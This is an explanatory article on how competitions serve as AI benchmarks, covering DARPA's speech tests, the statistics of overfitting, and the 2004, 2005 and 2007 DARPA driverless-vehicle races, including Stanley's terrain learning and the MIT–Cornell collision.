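# Competitions as AI benchmarks: the DARPA challenges and the contests in theorem proving, planning and machine learning

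## How a competition becomes a benchmark

Much of the public evidence about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do comes from competitions. Since the 1990s, government agencies, universities and companies have staged races for driverless vehicles, recurring tournaments for programs that prove theorems or draw up plans, and contests to predict data that the organisers withhold. In a competition, independent teams enter systems, and an organiser runs them all under the same rules and ranks them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which anyone can use to compare systems, even outside a competition.

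People confuse competitions with benchmarks because a competition so often leaves a benchmark behind. *DataPerf* (2022), which introduces a suite of tests for building datasets, defines a benchmark partly as the "key leave-behind" of each public contest. After the event, the organisers publish the tasks, and researchers who never entered measure new systems against the winner's score, sometimes for decades. A benchmark can also begin without a competition. Buyers used benchmarks to choose between computers before researchers used them to choose between algorithms. They ran one benchmark program on several machines to decide which to order, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that generations of students have used to test image classifiers, began as a data release. Freiesleben and Zezulka report in *The Benchmarking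 Epistemology* (2025) that the best methods now read about 99.87% of its digits correctly, so there is almost no room to tell a good method from a better one. This is called saturation, and most successful benchmarks eventually reach it.

### The parts of a test

A benchmark needs at least a task, a metric and a way to authenticate the result, according to Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*. The metric reduces performance to a number, such as the share of digits read correctly. Authentication is harder, because researchers who choose their own data and metric tend to favour their own method, often without meaning to. Stolovitzky and colleagues call this the "self-assessment trap". The usual remedy is a hidden test, with tasks or answers that the organisers keep from entrants until their systems run. Johann Bernoulli did something similar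 in 1696, when he published a problem he had already solved and invited the mathematicians of Europe to answer it. The problem was to find the curve along which a bead slides from one point to a lower one in the least time. Five solutions came in, one of them anonymous and probably Newton's. All five were correct, so the contest produced no ranking.

A competition adds a date, rival teams, a referee, a ranking and usually a prize or a title. The date stops the tuning and makes every entrant face the test at the same time. Rivalry helps because each team prepares its own system. When researchers compare their new method with older ones in a paper, they run the older ones themselves and have little reason to get the best results from them.

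### Three kinds of competition

An inducement prize pays for a feat that nobody has yet achieved. Stine (2009), in *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes*, a study for the US Congress, contrasts it with a recognition prize such as a Nobel, which honours work already done. Britain's Longitude Act of 1714 offered an inducement prize for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea to within half a degree, and John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, won it with the marine chronometer. The desert races for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, also offered inducement prizes. Because the sponsor sets the requirement in advance, there may be no winner, as happened in NASA's 2008 competition for machines that dig simulated lunar soil. Sponsors like these prizes because they reach people whom no grant committee would have thought to fund. Stine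 lists duplicated effort as a drawback, along with the temptation for rivals to keep their findings to themselves.

Recurring academic contests give a research field the same sort of test every year or every few years, with a title and perhaps a publication as the reward. Examples include RoboCup, whose robots have played football since 1997, and CASC, the annual contest for theorem provers. Results can be compared over time only to the extent that the organisers keep the difficulty steady or can correct for changes in it. Otherwise, scores may rise just because the test was easier that year.

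In a prediction contest, entrants receive data with the answers attached and must predict answers that the organisers have withheld for further cases. CASP, begun in 1994, asks teams to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins whose structures only the organisers know. The AI system AlphaFold showed unprecedented accuracy there in 2020, and two of its makers won a share of a Nobel Prize for the work four years later. CASP also recurs every two years, so the kinds of contest overlap. The main difference is that an entrant wins an inducement prize by meeting a set standard and the other two kinds by beating the other entrants.

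### The common task method

The prediction contest got its modern form from DARPA's research programmes in speech and language. DARPA had funded much of early AI, and researchers had promised a lot in return. In the summer of 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose research the agency supported, assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system before the autumn. Researchers failed to keep such promises, and budgets shrank. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs fiercely criticised speech recognition, complaining that its practitioners built elaborate systems and learned nothing certain from them. From 1975 to 1986 the US government funded almost no research on speech recognition or machine translation.

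Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restored funding by tying it to evaluation. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* credits the idea to Wayne and Fred Jelinek of IBM, and presents it as a reply to Pierce's charge that the glamour of theory had deceived the field. Under the common task method, also called the Common Task Framework, the sponsor defines one task and gives every group the same training data. A neutral body then scores all the groups on the same withheld data, using the same metric.

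An early trial in March 1987 needed detailed rules, which Pallett set out in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* for the National Bureau of Standards, the US measurement agency now known as NIST. Groups at Carnegie Mellon University and the firm BBN each had to recognise 100 recorded sentences about naval resources, either from ten speakers new to the system or from four whose voices it had been trained on. They ran the test once with a grammar that limited which words could follow which, and once without. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word and added none, and a group could not improve its percentage by leaving out sentences that its system had failed to parse. Visitors to both laboratories also read 30 sentences aloud, but the systems were so slow that they got through only three to five of these in the half hour set aside.

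The rules forbade the groups to tune their systems by repeatedly running them on the test material. They did allow repeat runs to compare different grammars, algorithms and architectures, and Pallett conceded that such heavy use "constitutes training on test material". The test recordings were new to the systems, but both groups had the full list of 2,200 sentences, written by BBN, from which the organisers drew the test. Some of the grammars had been fitted to that list.

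Text was harder to score than speech because there is no agreed right output for "understanding" a message. *Message Understanding* (Sundheim 1992) describes how DARPA's researchers recast the task as information extraction, in which a system pulls out who did what, where and when, first from short naval messages and later from newswire articles. This made performance measurable, but it replaced the ability that had interested the sponsors with a narrower one. Nearly every competition since has had to make a similar substitution.

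Sponsors wanted the method because it let them check whether their money was producing progress without relying on the researchers' word. According to a 2011 conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the method began as insurance against fraud but also proved very good at spreading techniques, since groups sharing a task and data could see at once whose idea had worked. Some groups joined without any funding. NIST became the referee, and by 1994 Pallett's summary of the *NIST-ARPA Interagency Agreement* (ARPA was DARPA's name at the time) listed the design, coordination and analysis of the tests among NIST's duties. Researchers had complained about being tested twice a year, but they were soon evaluating their own systems every hour.

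### Overfitting and the lucky winner

Hourly evaluation helps a team improve its system quickly, but it can just as quickly lead to overfitting, which means tuning the system to the particular test so that its score overstates how well it does on similar tasks. This can happen without cheating, because a team that tries a hundred small changes and keeps the ones that score best will keep some that helped only by chance.

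Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, imagine entrants with no skill who try to predict the flips of a fair coin. On a test of 20 flips, a single entrant has about a 2.1% chance of getting at least 15 right, a score of 75% or better. If 100 entrants guess independently, the chance that none of them does so well is 0.979^100, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one does is about 88%. The winner's true accuracy is still 50%, and on another 20 flips the winner would probably score closer to that. A longer test brings the winning score nearer to the true accuracy. With 2,000 flips, the best of 100 guessers would typically score around 53%.

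Strictly speaking, nobody in this example has overfitted, since each entrant guessed once and tuned nothing. But a single team that made 100 attempts and reported the best would face the same odds. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *AI competitions don't produce useful models*, calls the group version "overfitting of the crowds" and points out that limiting each team to one submission does not protect against it.

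Real entrants have some skill and real tests have more than 20 items, so the distortion is usually smaller. Møllersen and Holsbø also work through a case with 1,000 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and a test of 3,000 items. The expected top score is about 91.7%. Even an error of under two points can hide a real improvement. A new system with a true accuracy of 91% would be better than all the others, but it would have only about one chance in ten of matching the expected top score. Anyone who reads the leaderboard as a list of true abilities would probably dismiss it.

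These figures assume that the entrants' errors are independent, which is seldom true when everyone builds on the same published methods, so they may well overstate the danger. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public with final rankings in over a hundred prediction contests and found little evidence of serious overfitting from the re-use of test data. The possibility of a lucky winner is still a reason to check how many teams entered and how long the test was before drawing conclusions from a narrow margin.

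### General capability

Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what a score supports when the test was long, well hidden and used once. If the test items had no influence on the systems, are independent draws from one fixed population of cases, and are numerous enough, then a system's average error on the test is a fair estimate of its average error on further cases from that population. The result also covers comparisons between entrants, but it does not extend to cases from elsewhere. A classifier that leads on one collection of photographs may not lead on another. To claim that its makers have advanced image recognition in general takes a further argument, with its own evidence, about how the collection relates to the wider task. Psychologists face the same problem with intelligence tests, and their term for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, construct validity, is now used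 in the study of benchmarks.

General capability is a system's ability to do well on kinds of task it was not specially prepared for, without engineers adapting it between tasks. Systems can have more or less of it. A ranking is poor evidence of general capability, partly because it depends on the other entrants. A system that fails most of the test may take first place in a weak field, and the same system could come last the following year without having changed.

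The more serious difficulty is that organisers announce the task months ahead so that teams can prepare for it, and the definition of general capability rules out such preparation. If fifty engineers spend a year building a vehicle that crosses a desert, its success is evidence of what those engineers can build for deserts. That may be very good evidence for a sponsor who needs desert vehicles, but the race does not test whether the same vehicle could cope with a city street.

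Organisers can narrow the gap by hiding more from entrants. They can withhold the test items but tell entrants exactly what sort to expect, as DARPA's speech tests did. They can also withhold the kind of problem, so that a team has to submit a program without knowing what it will face. The more they hide, the less of the score can come from preparation for the specific task. A team can still prepare for the range of problems it thinks the organisers are likely to choose, and this helps more when the range is narrow.

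## The DARPA Grand Challenges of 2004 and 2005

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, the US Congress set the armed forces the goal of making a third of their operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. According to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, more than a decade of military funding had produced only "a few slow and clumsy prototypes" by 2002.

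Congress had also authorized DARPA to award up to $10 million a year in prizes for advanced technology, although any competition that paid out more than $1 million needed the approval of a senior Pentagon official. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that in 2003 it chose to use this authority for driverless ground vehicles. It hoped a race would attract people who had never worked with the Department of Defense. A race would also test whole vehicles at realistic speeds, which research on single components and algorithms did not.

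### The task

DARPA held two desert races under the name Grand Challenge, with nearly the same rules. A vehicle with nobody aboard had to cross more than 130 miles of the Mojave desert in under ten hours. The fastest to do so would win $1 million in 2004 and $2 million in 2005. Shortly before the start, each team received a computer file that listed waypoints by latitude and longitude. For each stretch, the file gave a speed limit and the width of the corridor the vehicle had to stay in. Under DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* for 2004, officials would stop and disqualify any vehicle that crossed the corridor's edge.

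Once a vehicle had started, its team could not help it. Officials followed in a control vehicle and could halt it by radio. The entrants did not have to handle moving traffic. When one caught up with another in 2005, officials paused the slower one so that the faster one could drive round it as a fixed obstacle. DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically drive the whole course, so the difficulty lay mainly in the software.

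In 2005 the file specified the route with 2,935 waypoints, about one every 72 metres, and a corridor between 3 and 30 metres wide. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) point out in *Stanley*, their account of that year's winning vehicle, that this left no need to plan a route. The race mainly tested whether vehicles could find the road and avoid obstacles at speed. In its rules DARPA had described future combat vehicles that would work without "pre-programmed routes", so even a winner would fall some way short of what the agency had in mind.

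As in its speech tests, DARPA told teams what kind of test to expect but kept the exact test secret. Teams could therefore practise on similar desert tracks for as long as their money lasted.

### The first race

DARPA received 106 applications for the 2004 race. Twenty teams brought vehicles to a speedway in Fontana, California, for a qualifying event in which they had to complete a 1.3-mile course. DARPA admitted 15 of them to the race. It counts 15 starters, but AFCEA, a military communications association, reports that two teams withdrew just before the race, and Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004) reports 13 starters.

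On 13 March 2004, none of the vehicles got far. One crashed into a fence, another went into reverse after meeting some sagebrush, and a few did not move. Carnegie Mellon University's entry went farthest, covering about 7.4 of the 142 miles before it took a hairpin bend too fast. Nobody won the prize.

*Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) nevertheless calls the race a technical success, because the leading vehicles kept up speeds that nobody had demonstrated before. Urmson belonged to the Carnegie Mellon team. A rival, Team Overbot (2005), was less impressed, noting that the Carnegie Mellon vehicle had crashed three times in eight miles. It also reported that Team DAD, another front-runner, privately admitted to doing little more than follow the centre line of the corridor as precisely as possible. This report is second-hand, but if it is right, a vehicle could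 do comparatively well in 2004 with good satellite positioning and little ability to perceive the ground.

### From 195 applications to 23 finalists

DARPA announced a second race almost at once, and 195 teams applied. The permit to use federal land allowed at most 25 vehicles on the route, so DARPA eliminated teams in three stages.

DARPA first asked for a five-minute video of the vehicle in operation. Of the 195 teams, 136 sent one, and at least two members of DARPA's technical staff assessed each. In May 2005 pairs of officials visited the 118 teams that had passed. They watched each vehicle make three runs over a course of about 200 metres with turns and obstacles. DARPA invited 40 teams to the semifinal and put nine on a reserve list. After second visits in August it admitted three of the nine, for a total of 43.

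The last stage was an eight-day qualification event, again at Fontana. The course was about 2.5 miles long and included a narrow gate, a steep slope, a vehicle to pass and a 100-foot tunnel that blocked satellite signals. This time the teams had the route in advance. DARPA reports that 23 vehicles finished at least one run and only five finished all three runs. DARPA sent the 23 best-performing teams to the final.

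According to DARPA, every selection stage predicted the final result. It found a "significant correlation" between video scores and distance driven in the desert, a good one for the site visits and a high one for the qualification event. Consistent with this, the first three vehicles to start, in an order set by their performance at Fontana, took the first three places. But DARPA gave Congress no coefficients, and it could compare the stages with the final only for teams it had let through. How the other 172 applicants would have done is unknown. Princeton, one of the finalists, was nearly among them. According to the team's own account, Princeton PAVE's *2005 Grand Challenge*, its car failed to avoid several trash cans at the first site visit and got in only from the reserve list, but later drove most of the route.

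### The second race

DARPA closed the area around the course in late July and released the route two hours before the start on 8 October 2005. The 132-mile course began on a dry lake bed and had more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees. Beer Bottle Pass, a steep, narrow descent with a sheer drop on one side, was near the end. The vehicles left at five-minute intervals, and five of the 23 reached the finish.

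| Place | Vehicle | Team | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stanley | Stanford Racing Team | 19.1 mph |
| 2 | Sandstorm | Red Team (Carnegie Mellon) | 18.6 mph |
| 3 | H1ghlander | Red Team Too (Carnegie Mellon) | 18.2 mph |
| 4 | Kat-5 | Gray Team | 17.5 mph |
| 5 | TerraMax | Team TerraMax (Oshkosh Truck) | 10.2 mph |

Stanley, a converted Volkswagen Touareg, took 6 hours 53 minutes and won by about 11 minutes. The first four vehicles finished within the ten-hour limit. TerraMax, a 30,000-pound truck, had covered about 80 miles when officials stopped it at sunset. It stayed in the desert overnight with its engine running and finished the next day, but at its average speed the route takes nearly 13 hours, which is over the limit. The best of the other 18 vehicles covered 81 miles, and the median for the whole field was 26 miles.

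The event cost DARPA about $7.8 million, plus the $2 million prize. The $7.8 million paid for contractors, route surveys, site visits, tracking networks and the lease of 30 pickup trucks to follow the entrants, but not for the competing vehicles. DARPA barred teams from charging their expenses to government contracts, and Stanford alone had about 50 people and the backing of Volkswagen and Intel. The full cost was therefore well above $9.8 million, but nobody seems to have calculated the total.

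### How Stanley learned which ground was drivable

Five laser range finders on Stanley's roof, tilted down at different angles, measured the shape of the ground to about 22 metres ahead. Its software divided the ground into a grid. At first, Thrun and colleagues classified a cell as an obstacle if it contained two nearby points that differed in height by more than 15 centimetres. They classified a cell with readings but no such pair as drivable, and a cell without readings as unknown.

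This rule detected obstacles that were not there. To turn a laser reading into a height, the computer needs an estimate of the vehicle's tilt. An error of 0.3 degrees makes a point 30 metres away appear about 16 centimetres too high or too low, which exceeds the threshold. In one set of data, the rule marked 12.6% of known drivable ground as obstacles, and such errors could force the vehicle off the road.

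The team found that the false differences in height grew with the time between the two readings, because the error in the estimated tilt drifted. They replaced the fixed rule with a probabilistic test that treated each measured difference as uncertain, with a variance proportional to the time between readings. A large difference was therefore strong evidence of an obstacle if the two readings were almost simultaneous, and weaker evidence if they were further apart.

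The test had several parameters, including the height threshold and the rate at which the error grows, and the team had a program learn them from human driving. A person drove the car only over clear ground, and the program labelled the cells under the car as drivable and a strip on either side as obstacle. Many of the obstacle labels were wrong, since the desert beside a track is often flat, but producing them took almost no effort. The program then changed one parameter at a time, kept each change that improved the match with the labels, and halved the step size when no change helped.

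On separate test data, the share of drivable ground marked as obstacle fell from 12.6% to 0.002%, while the share of the roadside marked as obstacle fell only from 22.6% to 22.0%. The roadside figure is needed to interpret the first result because software that marked everything as drivable would also produce no false alarms.

A range of 22 metres is enough for driving at 25 mph, but the team estimated that Stanley would need to reach 35 mph. A camera could see farther, but a road's colour in the image changes with the light, the surface and the dust on the lens, so no fixed description of a road would work. Stanley's software instead used the lasers to learn what drivable ground looked like as the vehicle drove. It took a patch of ground 10 to 20 metres ahead that the lasers had shown to be clear, located the patch in the camera image and stored its colours as a small number of clusters.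 It then classified more distant pixels as drivable if they had similar colours and were connected to the patch. When Stanley moved from pavement to grass at the qualification event, the software adapted in under a second.

Since colour can also change on flat ground, the camera affected only Stanley's speed. If the software found no clear path for 40 metres ahead, the car slowed to 25 mph. Thrun and colleagues estimate that the run would have taken about 7 hours 5 minutes without the camera, and Stanley might then have lost the race.

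This kind of learning needs no advance knowledge of the particular road, and it is the part of Stanley that looks most like a general ability. Other parts relied on conditions in the desert. One of the most useful routines kept the vehicle near the middle of the road. Rocks, brush and fence posts mostly lie along the sides of desert tracks, so Stanley could avoid most of them without detecting them. The software could not tell tall grass from rocks, but this seldom mattered on this course.

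### Two hours with the route

Stanford made little use of the two hours between the release of the route and the start. A program took about 20 seconds on a laptop to smooth the path and calculate speeds. The team gave Stanley no other information about the course.

Carnegie Mellon's Red Team had people as well as planning software work on the file. Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues (2005) observe in *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain* that a good human driver who knows a course slows down before the rough parts and chooses a line through each bend. Robots did not yet do this unaided. So the team used what it knew of the terrain to plan beforehand where in the corridor each vehicle should drive and how fast, and then checked the result. It produced two routes, one for Sandstorm and one for H1ghlander.

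This was within the rules, since DARPA banned human help only once a vehicle was on the course. But it complicates the comparison, because the Red Team's times reflect both the vehicles and the people who had studied the route for them. It is hard to say how much the preparation helped. Team Overbot thought it was of little use, since Carnegie Mellon had done the same in 2004 and crashed anyway. In 2005 both Red Team vehicles finished, but Stanley beat them without this kind of preparation.

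The file alone was probably not enough for any team. In Beer Bottle Pass the corridor lined up poorly with the real road, and Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre. Thrun and colleagues suspect that driving 66 centimetres farther left would have been fatal in many places. Team DAD's reported method of 2004 would therefore probably not have got a vehicle through the pass.

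### How much of the gain was progress

DARPA told Congress that in 19 months the teams had gone from vehicles that could complete "only 5 percent of the route" to four that finished within the time limit. The 5 percent figure is correct (7.4 of 142 miles), but the two races used different routes, and the distance a vehicle covers depends on where the hard places are. A vehicle that cannot manage a hairpin will travel 7 miles if the hairpin is at mile 7 and 100 miles if it is at mile 100. In 2005 the most difficult passage came near the end. Some of the gain may therefore be due to the course, but nobody can measure how much directly because no 2004 vehicle ran unchanged in 2005.

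Some of the 2005 entrants also drove the 2004 route, which gives indirect evidence of whether the vehicles had improved. According to the Stanford team's technical paper, which DARPA attached to its report, Stanley covered the first 8.5 miles in December 2004, farther than any vehicle had gone in the 2004 race. In July 2005 it drove the whole route apart from the public roads, with six failures that would each have ended a real race. After the 2005 final, Princeton's car also drove all of the 2004 route, although people steered it around mud and ruts. These were practice runs, and Stanford had been testing on the route for months, so it was no longer a hidden test. Even so, the results are hard to explain unless the vehicles had become much better.

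The percentage of the route completed may understate the improvement. Stanford measured its progress by the average distance between failures that required a person to take over. That distance rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005, and the last 418 miles before the qualification event were free of failures. If failures occurred at random and at a steady rate, a vehicle that failed every 20 miles on average would have a chance of e^(−132/20), or about 1 in 700, of completing 132 miles. For an even chance, it would have to average about 190 miles between failures. Real failures are less regular because they cluster on difficult ground, but a team could clearly make its vehicle many times more reliable and still not finish the route.

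A single run is a rough measure of a vehicle. Princeton's car stopped after 9.6 miles and came 19th. Princeton PAVE traced the failure to software that did not fully delete obstacles the car had passed, so thousands of them accumulated and overwhelmed the computers. The team fixed this by changing one line of code in three places, and the car then drove most of the 2005 route, including Beer Bottle Pass at night. Its official distance fairly measured its reliability that day, but was a poor guide to how well it could drive.

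### The demonstration and the 2015 goal

DARPA concluded that the finishers "demonstrate conclusively" that autonomous vehicles can cross rugged terrain at militarily relevant distances and speeds. They did show that this is possible, and a single finisher would have been enough. The result is weaker evidence that such vehicles are dependable, since 18 of the 23 did not finish. DARPA also called the route representative of military resupply missions, but the area was closed beforehand and each vehicle was followed by someone with a stop switch, which would not happen on such a mission.

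In the same paragraph DARPA conceded that building a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments, including urban terrain and close to people on foot and in other vehicles, "remains a challenge". Thrun and colleagues wrote that Stanley, their winning vehicle, could not drive in traffic, which they considered the most important problem left open. DARPA made traffic the subject of its next race, in 2007.

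The goal of making a third of the military's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 seems to have lapsed quietly. DARPA's retrospective for the tenth anniversary of the first race, in March 2014, does not mention it (DARPA 2014). Its examples of military progress are Oshkosh's unmanned TerraMax for the Marine Corps and TORC Robotics' continuing development work, also on Marine Corps vehicles. With these projects still at that stage, the military could hardly have met the goal a year later.

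## The DARPA Urban Challenge of 2007

On 3 November 2007, eleven driverless vehicles drove at the same time around the streets of a disused air force base in Victorville, California. In the desert races, officials had paused a slow vehicle to let a faster one pass. In the Urban Challenge, the vehicles had to deal with one another and with human-driven cars at up to 30 mph. They had to stay in lane, take turns at junctions, merge, overtake and park while obeying California's traffic laws. DARPA offered $2 million for first place, $1 million for second and $500,000 for third. It also gave some teams research contracts, which it had not done for the desert races.

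### Rules and scoring

Each team had to complete three missions, each a list of checkpoints, in the shortest time. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues (2008), in *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened*, explain that DARPA penalised erroneous or dangerous driving by adding time, so the ranking depended partly on how many minutes it added for each fault. An unsafe or illegal manoeuvre could also put a vehicle out of the race.

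DARPA gave each team two files. One was a map of the whole road network, with the positions of roads, lanes, junctions and parking spaces. The other was the mission, which teams received five minutes before their vehicle started, according to DARPA. In 2005 closely spaced waypoints had fixed the route, but in 2007 the software had to plan its own route between checkpoints and find another if a road was blocked.

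The published accounts disagree on several details. DARPA dates the release of the map to 1 November, two days before the race, while Fletcher and colleagues put it 24 hours before. Fletcher and colleagues give the distance as 60 miles, as do Urmson and colleagues, who built the winning vehicle but later write that the finalists had to drive 52 miles. Urmson and colleagues count fifty human-driven vehicles on the course, while DARPA counts thirty traffic cars. A chase vehicle carrying an official with a stop switch also followed each of the eleven entrants. Traffic cars, chase vehicles and entrants add up to 52, so the figure of fifty may include the driverless entrants as well as the human-driven vehicles.

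### Three qualifying areas

Of 89 teams that applied, DARPA invited 35 to an eight-day qualification event at the base, after judging papers and videos and visiting teams to see their vehicles drive. It tested them in three areas:

- **Area A** was a tight circuit with two-way traffic. Vehicles had to judge gaps between moving cars, then merge into the traffic or turn across it without waiting too long. Urmson and colleagues write that many vehicles found this the hardest part.
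- **Area B** was a 2.8-mile course without moving traffic. It tested lane keeping, included a stretch lined with parked cars and obstacles, and required each vehicle to park between two cars and back out again.
- **Area C** had a series of four-way stops, where the first to arrive goes first. Officials then blocked roads, and the vehicle had to make a U-turn and plan a new route.

At a four-way stop, the software has to keep track of the order in which cars arrived. During DARPA's visit to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in June 2007, the software on MIT's vehicle briefly lost track of a waiting car. When it detected the car again, it assigned the car a new number and treated it as a new arrival, so MIT's vehicle went out of turn. Urmson's team avoided this problem by recording when each stop line became occupied, without trying to identify the cars. If a car briefly disappeared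 from the sensor data, its stop line kept its place in the queue.

DARPA reports that entrants hit only one traffic car over the eight days. Eleven teams reached the final. The event tested mechanical readiness as well as software. Princeton's team did not reach the final, and PAVE's *2007 Urban Challenge* puts much of the blame on faulty brakes, which kept the car from passing the basic emergency-stop test until minutes before the deadline.

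### The results

Officials had removed almost half the vehicles by mid-morning on race day, and six finished the course. They stopped TerraMax, the truck that had spent a night in the desert in 2005, as it was about to drive into a building. The University of Central Florida's car had left the road and pulled into a carport.

| Vehicle | Team | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boss | Tartan Racing (Carnegie Mellon) | 1st |
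| Junior | Stanford Racing Team | 2nd, about 19 minutes behind |
| Odin | VictorTango (Virginia Tech) | 3rd, about 26 minutes behind |
| Skynet | Team Cornell | Finished with some human intervention |
| Talos | MIT | Finished with some human intervention |
| Ben | Ben Franklin Racing Team (University of Pennsylvania) | Finished with some human intervention |

Junior crossed the finish line a minute before Boss, but the vehicles had started one at a time, and officials spent the night reviewing elapsed times and infractions before they announced the order. The top three vehicles all made mistakes. Boss made two needless U-turns and drove two extra miles, a bug repeatedly made Junior go round one section twice, and Odin drove partly off the road for short periods when its satellite positioning failed.

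The ranking is less exact than the times make it look. Unlike in DARPA's speech tests, where every group processed the same recordings, each Urban Challenge team had a different mission, and its vehicle met whatever traffic was there, including ten other experimental vehicles. A good vehicle could lose time or crash because of another team's bug.

### How Boss recovered from errors

Boss was a Chevrolet Tahoe with 17 sensors. Its builders assumed that their software would have bugs and that other vehicles would sometimes break the rules, so they wrote an error recovery system to ensure Boss "never gives up".

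The system kept a number called the recovery level, which was zero in normal driving and rose with each failure. Higher levels allowed riskier manoeuvres. If Boss could not make progress along a road, the system set goals progressively farther ahead in the same lane. If Boss could reach none of them, it backed up a short way to get a different view and tried again. If that failed too and there was a lane in the opposite direction, the system marked the road as blocked and ordered a U-turn. A separate program checked whether Boss had moved at least a metre in the past five minutes. If not, it picked a random movement nearby to try to dislodge the vehicle or clear a false reading. The system chose its goals without using data on surrounding obstacles, so a phantom obstacle could not affect the choice.

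Boss used its recovery system 17 times in the final. In 14 cases the lowest level was enough, and a spectator would usually have noticed nothing. The other three cases took up more than half of Boss's 11 minutes of recovery time. They included the needless U-turns, which Boss made because bugs caused its software to treat an empty road as permanently full of traffic. Without the recovery system, Boss might well have waited there until officials stepped in.

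The format rewarded this design because time counted toward the result, outside help would spoil a vehicle's run, and a risky move carried little danger on a closed course with a chase vehicle behind. On a public street, it may be better for a car that can't interpret its situation to stop and call a person.

### The MIT–Cornell collision

Fletcher and colleagues, from the MIT and Cornell teams, list seven collisions and near misses between robots during the six-hour race.

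| Time into race | Vehicles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 h | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet pulled out to pass a queue and met two oncoming robots |
| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben began moving into a lane where officials had just paused Knight Rider |
| 2 h | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path |
| 3 h | Caroline, Talos | The two collided in an open area |
| 4 h | Odin, Talos | Both entered the same road, and Talos braked and swerved |
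| 4 h 30 min | Skynet, Talos | The two collided at a junction |
| 5 h 20 min | Talos, Ben | Talos turned left across Ben's path |

Talos appears in five of the seven incidents. But MIT and Cornell worked from the webcast and vehicle logs and knew their own vehicles best, so they may have missed incidents among the others. Officials paused vehicles in the first three incidents, and without those pauses there might have been more than two collisions. DARPA's account calls the Skynet–Talos collision the first true accident of the day, although Talos and Caroline had touched about an hour and a half earlier.

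Skynet reached the junction first. Cornell's software modeled the lane with straight-sided shapes around DARPA's waypoints, which left out much of the real lane on this sharp turn. Concrete barriers took up a large part of the rest. Small changes in the laser readings could then make the planned path appear impossible, and the car braked each time this happened. Next, the software placed a phantom obstacle in the lane. It deleted the obstacle after about two seconds, but by then the planner had classified the lane as blocked, and Skynet reversed by a car's length.

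MIT's Talos should have been waiting behind Skynet's chase vehicle. A bug had made the lane on Talos's map three metres too wide, so it drove past the chase vehicle to the stop line, detected no traffic from the left and started to pass Skynet. MIT's software classified Skynet as a group of stationary objects. Fixed objects often appear to creep in laser readings as the sensor moves, so the team had set the software to report an object as moving only above 3 metres per second. Skynet started forward again at about half that speed. Skynet's planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside the modelled lane, and Skynet's side-facing lasers could not measure speed. Talos then turned right to line up with its lane, directly in front of Skynet. The cars collided at walking pace, and both later finished.

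Some of this was simple error, like the lane that was too wide. But Fletcher and colleagues find three deeper causes. One was that it is hard to decide which laser readings belong to the same object. Cornell's method sometimes detected objects that weren't there, and MIT's more cautious method missed slow cars.

Another was that neither vehicle's software predicted what the other vehicle would do. People avoid driving in front of an occupied car even when it is standing still. Earlier that day the driver of a chase vehicle had mounted the kerb to keep clear of Skynet, though there was room to pass on the road. The traffic drivers, who could not make eye contact with a robot, had started watching its front wheels. Some teams had a partial remedy. Boss's software, for instance, kept classifying a car as active traffic for some time after it had stopped.

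The remaining cause was that both planners weighted lane boundaries too heavily relative to the distance to another vehicle. The teams had tuned their vehicles to get into lane quickly because the oncoming traffic in Area A of the qualification event required it. The road at the junction was one-way, so there was no need to hurry. Skynet was also standing much like the parked cars in Area B, which Talos had correctly driven around. This looks like a mild case of overfitting, since behaviour that had helped both teams qualify contributed to a crash a few days later on the same base.

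### What the course left out

Urmson and colleagues note that the vehicles never encountered pedestrians, traffic lights, adversarial drivers or bumper-to-bumper traffic. Professionals drove the traffic cars, which had safety cages and radios. The race therefore tested whether vehicles could follow the rules of the road in cooperative traffic. This was much more than the desert races had tested, but well short of what city driving requires.

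It was also short. McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008), in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications*, used the results to estimate how reliable the vehicles were. They belonged to a team from Ford and its partners, whose truck, XAV-250, was one of the finalists. As in the calculation for the desert course, the chance of completing x miles at α random failures per mile is e^(−αx). They set this equal to the share of finalists that finished and solved for α:

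- 2005: α = −ln(5/23) / 132 ≈ 0.012 failures per mile
- 2007: α = −ln(6/11) / 60 ≈ 0.010 failures per mile

Both results come to roughly one failure per 100 miles. The second is generous because it counts the three vehicles that needed help as successes. Counting them as failures raises the rate to about 2.2 per 100 miles. But the task had become much harder, so even an unchanged rate would mean the vehicles had improved.

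American drivers at the time averaged about 1.1 million miles between injuries. McBride and colleagues concluded that people were about four orders of magnitude better than the robots at avoiding minor accidents, and perhaps six at avoiding fatal ones. The comparison is loose because it counts failures that injured nobody, such as a robot ending its race in a carport. But no race of this length could have shown that a vehicle was as safe as a person. To be 95% confident that a vehicle fails less than once every 1.1 million miles, a tester needs about 3.3 million miles without a failure, and the eleven finalists together drove at most 660 miles.

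### Driverless taxis

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team in 2005. The project became Waymo, now a sister company of Google. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) dates its public driverless service to 2020 in Phoenix, 2022 in San Francisco and 2023 in Los Angeles. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body.)

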